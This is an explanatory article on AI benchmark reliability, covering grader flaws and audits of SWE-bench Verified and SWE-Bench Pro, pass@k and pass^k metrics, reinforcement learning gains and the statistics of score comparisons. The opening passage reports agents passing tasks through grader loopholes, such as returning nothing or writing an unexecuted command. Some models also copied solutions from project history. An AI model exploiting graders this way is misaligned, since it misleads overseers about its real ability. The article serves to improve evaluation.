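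In some τ-bench tasks, a customer asks for something the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The grader only checked that the database hadn't changed, so an agent that returned nothing passed these tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in its query, even where the database would never execute it. The researchers found a second flaw after agents passed another type of attack in every trial run. The agents were supposed to make the application contact a forbidden server, but they could reach the server directly.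 Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

### Reading the transcripts

Tests of the grader cover only the mistakes its designers thought of. Anthropic's staff regularly read transcripts to see whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. They don't take a score at face value until someone has read some transcripts.

In CORE-Bench, a reader found several grading errors. The benchmark's tasks give an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper, and the agent has to run the code and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran it in a different agent harness, Claude Code, and reported the errors to the benchmark's developers. They describe what followed in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

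The new harness alone raised the score to 78%. The developers then marked eight answers as correct after checking them by hand and removed one task whose dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%. Of the 53-point gain, 36 points came from the harness and 17 from the corrections.

Some of the grading errors came from rounding. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range that those runs implied. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range shrank to that single value, and the grader rejected answers that differed only in rounding. According to Anthropic, it penalised an answer of 96.12 where it expected 96.124991. Other answers failed because the agent had used a valid method that the developers hadn't anticipated. The developers missed these errors when they built the benchmark because the best agents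 then scored about 20%, and genuine failures far outnumbered unfair ones.

The corrected score isn't comparable with the others because only the top entry on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard has a manually checked result. Other agents may still be losing points to the same errors. Claude Code also isn't a better harness for every model. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the developers' own harness and 42% in Claude Code.

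### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from resolved bug reports in 12 Python projects and its tests from the same projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

This was an easy way to get realistic tasks with graders attached, but the developers had written the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) listed the resulting problems: overly specific tests, vague bug reports, and software environments where even a correct fix could fail. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

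By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

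- 35.5% had narrow tests, which required details of the code that the bug report didn't mention.
- 18.8% had wide tests, which checked for functions that the report didn't ask for.
- 5.1% had other problems.

One task with narrow tests came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make a diagram feature use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name, so a model that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail before the tests ran.

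One task was based on a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate bugs. The tests covered all three, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that one and failed because of the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to be flawed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed only those 82 would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, failing only about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the flawed ones. Models can guess some unstated details from the surrounding code, but OpenAI also found that they had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

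### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified but uses the same kind of grading. A program extracted the tasks from the history of feature changes in public and private projects. At launch, the two best models scored 23.3% and 23.1%, according to Scale Labs, while most top models scored over 70% on Verified. Eight months later, the top score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

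In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran each task's tests and read the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

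OpenAI sorted the flaws into four categories. Some tests were too strict and required unstated details of the code. Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced. Some tests covered so little of the feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The last category was misleading prompts, which pointed to the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project. The description showed one space and the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the description exactly would fail.

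A score of 80.3% is puzzling if about 30% of the tasks are broken. To score that high, even a model that passed every sound task would have to pass broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the whole set. This minimum differs slightly between the two reviews.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
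| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main flaw is weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks passed, at least | 26 | 36 |

Weak tests explain part of this, because they make a task easier to pass. But even if the model passed every task in that category, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with other flaws. Some of those may also have had weak tests, since the engineers often chose several labels for one task. A model can also guess an unstated requirement from the project's conventions or remember the published fix. Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied the correct solution from the project's change history, according to The Decoder.

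The error rates from Datacurve's audit would limit even a perfect model to 75%, so the 80.3% score also shows that they can't apply equally to every model. A model that has seen the original fix, or is good at guessing what the developers did, will have fewer correct solutions rejected than an equally good programmer who solves the problem differently. That makes the benchmark unreliable for ranking models as well as for measuring how good they are.

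OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June. The change raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the findings of its audits but not its verdict on each task, so other developers can't recalculate their scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the results of manual reviews, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The same rule would apply to the internal benchmarks that companies cite when they release a model.

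OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. ExpertCrowd-SWE, which takes this approach, has task descriptions with a median length of 148 words, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines of code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Pigott has released 24 of the 100 tasks with their graders and keeps the other 76 private so that they don't end up in training data, so outsiders can't check most of the graders for the kinds of error that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

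## Scores from repeated attempts: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

When a team runs each task several times, the same results can produce very different scores, depending on whether the team measures how often a single attempt passes, how often at least one of several passes, or how often all of them pass.

### The metrics

Let p be the probability that a model succeeds in a single attempt at a task.

| Score | What it measures | Value for one task |
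|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | The chance that one attempt succeeds | p |
| avg@k | The share of k actual attempts that succeed | An estimate of p |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| pass^k | The chance that all k attempts succeed | p^k |

The score for a whole eval is the average over its tasks. The formulas assume that attempts are independent, so the model must start each attempt from scratch.

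Avg@k is used to reduce noise. According to Lambert, averaging ten runs of LiveCodeBench turned it from a noisy test into a very stable one.

Majority voting grades only the most common final answer from several attempts. If five attempts at a maths problem give 204, 204, 17, 81 and 350, the vote returns 204, which may be right even though most attempts were wrong. If the model usually makes the same mistake, the vote returns that mistake. Voting doesn't suit tasks like the login repair, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

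Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, and they found that the best temperature depends on k. For one small model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature helps when k is large because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works.

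*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service agents, which need to handle the same request properly every time. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of trials on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and much weaker on others.

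### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

A team can't know p exactly, but it can run n attempts at a task and count the successes, c. Running only five attempts to estimate pass@5 gives just a yes or no for each task, depending on whether any passed. It is better to run more, say ten, and consider every possible group of five among them.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. A group contains no success only if all k of its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

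pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With ten attempts and three successes, there are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

Yao and colleagues use the same counting for pass^k. A group consists entirely of successes if all its members come from the c successes, so

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With three successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because any five of those attempts include at least two failures.

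Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the eval. The n attempts are independent, so the probability that a given k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all groups of k attempts reduces the noise without changing that expected value.

Chen and colleagues point out that putting the observed success rate straight into the formula from the table gives a biased estimate of pass@k. For three successes in ten attempts, this method estimates pass@5 as 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. If a model succeeds half the time and gets two attempts per task, its true pass@2 is 0.75, but the method's estimates average 0.625.

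| Successes in two attempts | Probability | Shortcut | Counting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average result | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The shortcut is too low on average because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The shortcut overestimates pass^k on average because p^k steepens as p rises. In this example, it gives an average of 0.375 when the true pass^2 is 0.25.

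The unbiased estimates need at least k attempts per task. Chen and colleagues ran 200 attempts for values of k up to 100.

### Two models with the same pass@1

Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving every task. Model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| pass^8 | 0.4% | 50% |

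Someone who can recognise a good result and try again would prefer model A, but a company that wants to run an agent unattended would prefer model B if it knows which tasks the agent can do.

The two models also differ in how much they could learn from these tasks. Reinforcement learning needs groups that mix successful and failed attempts. With eight attempts per group, the expected share of mixed groups is pass@8 minus pass^8. This is 99.2% for model A and zero for model B, so model B would learn nothing more from these tasks even though half of its attempts fail.

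Some evals combine the metrics. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer service tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure consistency. The ratio is 1 for model B and 0.25 for model A. It also rises with accuracy, so it is best read alongside pass@1. A model with a 90% chance of passing each task would get 0.81.

### New abilities or more dependable ones

RLVR usually raises pass@1. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may now regularly solve problems that it used to solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k with a large k to distinguish between these explanations. They reasoned that if the starting model solves a problem even once in several hundred attempts, it already had the ability.

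Researchers compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by RLVR, on maths, code and problems that include images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. One experiment tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

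| RL training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions scored a higher pass@k than its own starting model at every k.

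Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR helps a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. This fits how the training works, since each update can only reinforce attempts the model itself produced. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal version of the argument, which holds that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the model can't produce any correct answers.

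### What a large k can and cannot show

With enough attempts, a model can get a short answer right by luck. A program that picked at random from the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of picking the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, but they can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing AIME problems that the model sometimes got right without any reasoning, then reading the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The starting model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model did so for four of six. These numbers are small, but the results on code showed the same pattern, and they are more reassuring because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

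Failing every attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability either. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 1,024 attempts 36% of the time. Given enough attempts, even random tokens would spell out a correct solution, so the set of problems counted as solvable depends on k.

The rarity of the success also matters. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who asks once. If training makes it appear half the time, that person benefits greatly, whether or not the ability is new.

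### How strong the evidence for a crossover is

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of problems. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

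*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model on 1,060 competition maths problems, with 128 attempts at each. The model's pass@1 was 11.4 points higher than its starting model's, but its pass@128 was 2.1 points lower. This counts against ProRL's claim as it applies to competition maths, though not necessarily as it applies to the other kinds of problem the model was trained on.

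The same study shows that many published crossovers are weak evidence. The scores for neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so a chance error affects a long stretch of the curve. Chen Yang therefore calculated a margin of error for the entire curve. A crossover counts only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. It no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. All four curves visibly crossed, but three of the crossings could have been noise.

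The token limit can also create or hide a crossover, because a model that runs out of tokens before answering gets no credit. DeepScaleR, another trained model, showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000, all on the same 1,000 problems. At 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out in 30.6% of its attempts and DeepScaleR in 12.2%. With 32,000 tokens and the 1,060 new problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL had clear crossovers but two 7-billion-parameter models had none, so the effect is real for some models but not universal.

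Where the crossovers were real, a few problems caused them. The starting model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. The ProRL model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. The success rate collapsed in this way on about 3% of the problems, and the trained models usually settled on one wrong answer for each. Without those problems, the crossovers disappeared. Most other hard problems became easier, so the small loss in pass@128 hides a large improvement on most problems and a collapse on a few.

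### Separating three kinds of gain

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) splits each change in pass@1 into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from answering before the tokens run out, and *reliability* is the gain from being right more often when the model does answer. *Reach* is the gain from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss from problems that only the trained model got wrong in all eight.

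The study covered 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from models that already reasoned at length. On physics problems, at the token limits used in training, finishing added an average of 1.7 points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Finishing mattered most where the starting model often ran out of tokens. It accounted for the whole physics gain of a later version of ProRL, which was trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

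Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets of physics and maths problems. Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, so Shan Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Just 3.5% of these apparent breakthroughs held up when the models made further attempts or someone read the solutions.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29 more school-level maths problems right after reinforcement learning, but the starting model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

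### Controlled experiments

Released models differ in training data, methods and duration, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Chen Yang therefore trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 new problems. Four versions had 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and a fifth learned from reference solutions.

On the hardest problems, which each model attempted up to 4,096 times, all four RL versions fell behind the starting model at around k = 200 and stayed behind. At k = 4,096, they solved between 10 and 17 fewer problems than the starting model. The crossover was statistically clear for only one of the four. The version that learned from reference solutions gained about half as much at k = 1 as the RL version with groups of eight attempts, but it still solved 24 more problems than the starting model at k = 4,096.

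Abdulsalam and colleagues found the opposite in an artificial setting, where they knew everything the model had learned before reinforcement learning. They first trained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, which might replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the two hardest of five levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

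It did this by learning shortcuts. The basic rules turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a", but the trained model went straight from "bae" to "a". It had seen both of the separate steps, but never a step that combined them. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked less well, because it also copied any invalid steps they contained. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

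This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of familiar steps. But the hardest problems were hard because solving them step by step took more than the 256 tokens allowed. A higher limit might have let the starting model solve some of them, just as extra tokens closed much of the gap in Shan Yang's study.

Learning from a stronger model seems a more reliable way to expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models 224 attempts at each problem, spread over the original, paraphrases, translations and versions with different numbers. On 60 recent AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model solved 47% at least once. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions raised this to 77%, and the released Qwen3 model, which also learned from larger models, reached 90%. In a separate family of maths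 models, the version trained with reinforcement learning did no better at large k than the version that was only fine-tuned.

Help from a teacher can also make a problem usable for reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher helps with selected problems until some attempts succeed, so that there are successes to reinforce. The method raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR did.

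The evidence on released maths models mostly supports Yue and colleagues. The gains come largely from finishing in time and being right more often. Their stronger claim, that RLVR can't take a model beyond its starting point, doesn't hold in the letter-rewriting experiment. Most of these tests used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and problems with a single answer, so they provide little evidence about the largest models or about agents that learn from many rounds of tool use.

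### Using pass@k for agents

A research team may want to know what a model can do in 1,000 attempts, but people who use an agent seldom do. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that pass@k makes almost any system look good if k is large enough. Brooker's example is a 20-sided die that "passes" when it lands on one particular number. Its pass@100 is 99.4%, although it fails 95% of the time. Someone who has to try an agent ten times to get one good result will think it is a bad agent. Many jobs also consist of several steps that must all succeed, which is why Brooker prefers pass^k.

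Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person waiting. The Codex results show how much the evaluator matters. One version solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. When Chen and colleagues generated 100 attempts and submitted the one the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When the tests picked the attempt, it solved 77.5%. So pass@100 describes what a user would get only if the product has a checker as good as the eval's grader. A proof checker comes close to this when the formal specification is right.

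A checker's mistakes limit how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose a coding agent repairs a bug in 5% of its attempts and submits the first repair that passes the tests. If the tests accept 8% of wrong repairs and reject 25% of correct ones, as Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro suggest, only 33% of the submitted repairs will be correct, however many attempts the agent makes. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the figure is 90%. Repeated attempts therefore work best when the checker's false-pass rate is far below the agent's success rate.

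For pass@k to be relevant, the failed attempts must also be harmless, as when a coding agent discards nine bad repairs and keeps the tenth. A customer service agent can't take back wrong refunds, so pass@1 and pass^k are the relevant scores for that kind of work.

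## When a difference between two scores is real

Running each task several times makes a score more precise, but it reduces only the random variation between attempts at the same task. A team comparing two models also has to consider which questions the eval happens to contain, how much chance affected each training run, and whether the machines ran both tests the same way.

### Four sources of random variation

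Suppose a team changes its reward and trains a new model, which scores 2 points higher on an eval than the old one. To judge whether the new reward is better, the team needs to know how much the score would vary if it repeated the whole experiment. The score could vary for four reasons.

| Source | What could differ in a repeat | What reduces the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The eval's writers could have chosen other questions of the same kind | More questions, or testing both models on the same ones |
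| Sampling | The model chooses its tokens partly at random | More attempts at each question |
| Training seed | A random number sets the order of the data and the attempts the model learns from | More training runs with each reward |
| Infrastructure | Machines differ in speed, memory and rounding errors | Identical settings and enough spare capacity |

Scores can vary widely even when a team changes nothing. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of the same model and harness on ARC-AGI-3, with scores ranging from 43.4 to 55.4 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4.0 points. Scores on single games varied much more, with a median standard deviation of 18.8 points.

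Some models are also more consistent than others. *AutoLab* (2026) gave 11 frontier models three attempts at each of its long research and engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the least variation. For four other models, the standard deviation across attempts at a task was at least 40% of the average score, so a single attempt gave little information about them.

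### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an eval as a random sample from all the questions its writers could have asked. The standard error estimates how far a score typically lies from the average the model would get on that larger set. For n independent questions with scores s, it is

SE = √(Var(s) / n)

If every answer is either right or wrong and the model gets a share p right, this becomes

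SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 30 competition problems and gets 21 right, or 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 54% to 86%. With 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.0 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

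The formula is too optimistic when questions come in related groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. MGSM consists of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of questions i and j from the same group:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

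Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's tests with Anthropic models, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM. It may also matter for SWE-bench, whose tasks come from only 12 projects.

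Extra attempts help only up to a point. Let x be the model's true success rate on a question, σ² the variance of a single attempt at it, and K the number of attempts per question. The variance of the average score is then

(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. More attempts per question reduce only the prediction noise. In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

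On a 30-question eval with that spread of difficulty, the standard error falls from 9.1 points with one attempt per question to 5.4 points with 32 attempts. Treating the 960 attempts as 960 separate questions would give a standard error of 1.6 points, which is far too low.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so in a true-or-false test with the same spread of success rates, each question would become a certain success or a certain failure. The prediction noise would disappear, but the variance from the choice of questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total would be the same as for one attempt at the normal temperature, and extra attempts could no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of whether models understand code. Lowering the temperature from 0.8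 to 0.2 made data noise the larger part of the total, which hardly changed.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Usually they answer the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models' scores on each question and calculates the standard error of the mean difference.

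For example, suppose model A solves 48% of 500 tasks and model B solves 52%.

| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 200 | 40 |
| A fails | 60 | 200 |

The models disagree on 100 of the 500 tasks. The difference is +1 on the 60 tasks that only B solves, −1 on the 40 that only A solves, and 0 on the other 400. The differences average 0.04 and have a variance of 100/500 − 0.04², or 0.198. The standard error is √(0.198 / 500), or 2.0 points, so the 4-point gap is 2.0 standard errors.

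Without pairing, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.48 × 0.52 / 500), or 3.2 points, and the same gap would be only 1.3 standard errors. If the models were equally good, a gap of at least 2.0 standard errors would appear by chance about 4.5% of the time, and one of at least 1.3 about 21% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the difference is significant only in the paired comparison.

Pairing requires the results for each question, which companies seldom publish. Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the scores. After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that on many evals the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score:

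SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the example, the rule gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so the gap is 1.8 standard errors. This is slightly more cautious than the exact calculation because these two models disagree less than the rule assumes. Some leaderboard gaps mean little by the same rule. On SWE-bench Verified, Fable 5 scored 95.0% and Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, a gap of about half a standard error.

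Pairing works best with repeated attempts. Wang estimated how large a difference must be to reach the 5% threshold on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 4 points | 8 points |
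| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing mainly reduces the noise from the questions, while averaging reduces the noise from sampling. Wang found that after pairing, sampling is usually the larger source of noise.

In one of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and run B scored above run A on SWE-bench Verified throughout. An unpaired analysis couldn't tell the two runs' scores apart. A paired analysis with one attempt per task put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

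When one training curve stays above another, the points are not independent confirmations of the difference, because they all use the same questions. Wang imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A always gets 50 right and model B always gets 52. Model B would be ahead in every run, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. A consistent gap between the curves is good evidence when most of the noise comes from sampling the models' answers, as it did in the SWE-bench experiment.

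### The smallest difference an eval can detect

Before running an experiment, a team can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the eval can reliably tell from noise. "Reliably" usually means that the eval would detect a difference of this size 80% of the time, while giving a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is then

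δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. The other two terms are each model's sampling variance divided by its number of attempts per question. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for the 80% detection rate.

Miller calculates the minimum detectable effect for 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, with σ² = 1/6 for both models and ω² = 1/9. It is 13.2 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 with ten. Miller derives the value of 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but that correlation gives 1/12, which lowers the effects to 12.9 and 6.8 points. With either value, the eval would usually miss a gain of 2 or 3 points. Two checkpoints from the same training run may be more alike than these two models, but even if ω² were zero, the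 minimum detectable effect with ten attempts per question would be about 3.6 points.

The same formula shows how many questions a new eval needs. Assuming no sampling noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions with Miller's value of ω² and 727 with the corrected value. Miller recommends at least 1,000. Many agent evals are much smaller because each task is expensive to write and run. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, has 89 tasks. With five attempts at each and the corrected value of ω², its minimum detectable effect would be about 11.5 points.

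Most evals contain tasks that some models solve some of the time. Differences between models on these tasks can arise by chance, just as they can on multiple-choice questions. One defence of small agent evals is that nobody solves a very hard task by guessing. Wang accepts this in extreme cases, since a model that solves an important open problem has shown something even though the sample size is one.

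### What the Olmo 3 team measured

Ettinger and colleagues ran each eval in their suite three times on 14 models. They calculated the standard deviation for each model and averaged these standard deviations over the models.

| Eval | Attempts per question in each run | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1 | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval | 1 | 1.24 |
| IFEval | 1 | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic | 1 | 0.56 |
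| AIME 2024 | 32 | 0.54 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10 | 0.29 |
| MATH | 1 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 1 | 0.22 |

AIME 2024 appears in the stable group only because the team used avg@32. A single attempt at its 30 questions would vary far more.

The difference between the scores of two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run's score. For GPQA, the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.1 points, and for AIME 2024 it is about 0.8. When the team extended reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model, its GPQA score fell from 58.1 to 56.7, which could easily be noise. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 76.8 to 80.6, a gain of nearly five standard deviations, so sampling almost certainly doesn't explain it.

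These figures leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because every run used the same ones. This omission is serious for AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the choice of questions would contribute a standard error of 5.3 points to each score, about ten times the measured 0.54. Comparing both versions on the same questions cancels some of this error, but how much depends on the results for each question. The extra training also raised the AIME 2025 score by 5.6 points and the ZebraLogic score by 4.1, which is further evidence that the improvement is real.

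The measurement also leaves out variation from the training seed, because the team tested finished models instead of retraining them. It captures infrastructure effects only if conditions changed between the three runs. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists batch size and how the software splits a model across processors as further sources of variation.

Lambert suggests treating a gap of about 1 point between scores announced by two companies as noise. That is reasonable for large question sets with little sampling noise. On a 30-question contest or an 89-task agent eval, much larger gaps can also be noise.

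Researchers still often judge results only by how much scores vary between runs. *BOP-Refer* (2026), a test of whether models can locate objects in images, reports three full runs for each model, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points on one of its measures. It treats Gemini 4 Carbon's 13.8-point lead as meaningful, but not the gaps of up to 1.0 point between similar models such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. This is sensible for the images in the test, but it ignores the possibility that other images would have favoured another model.

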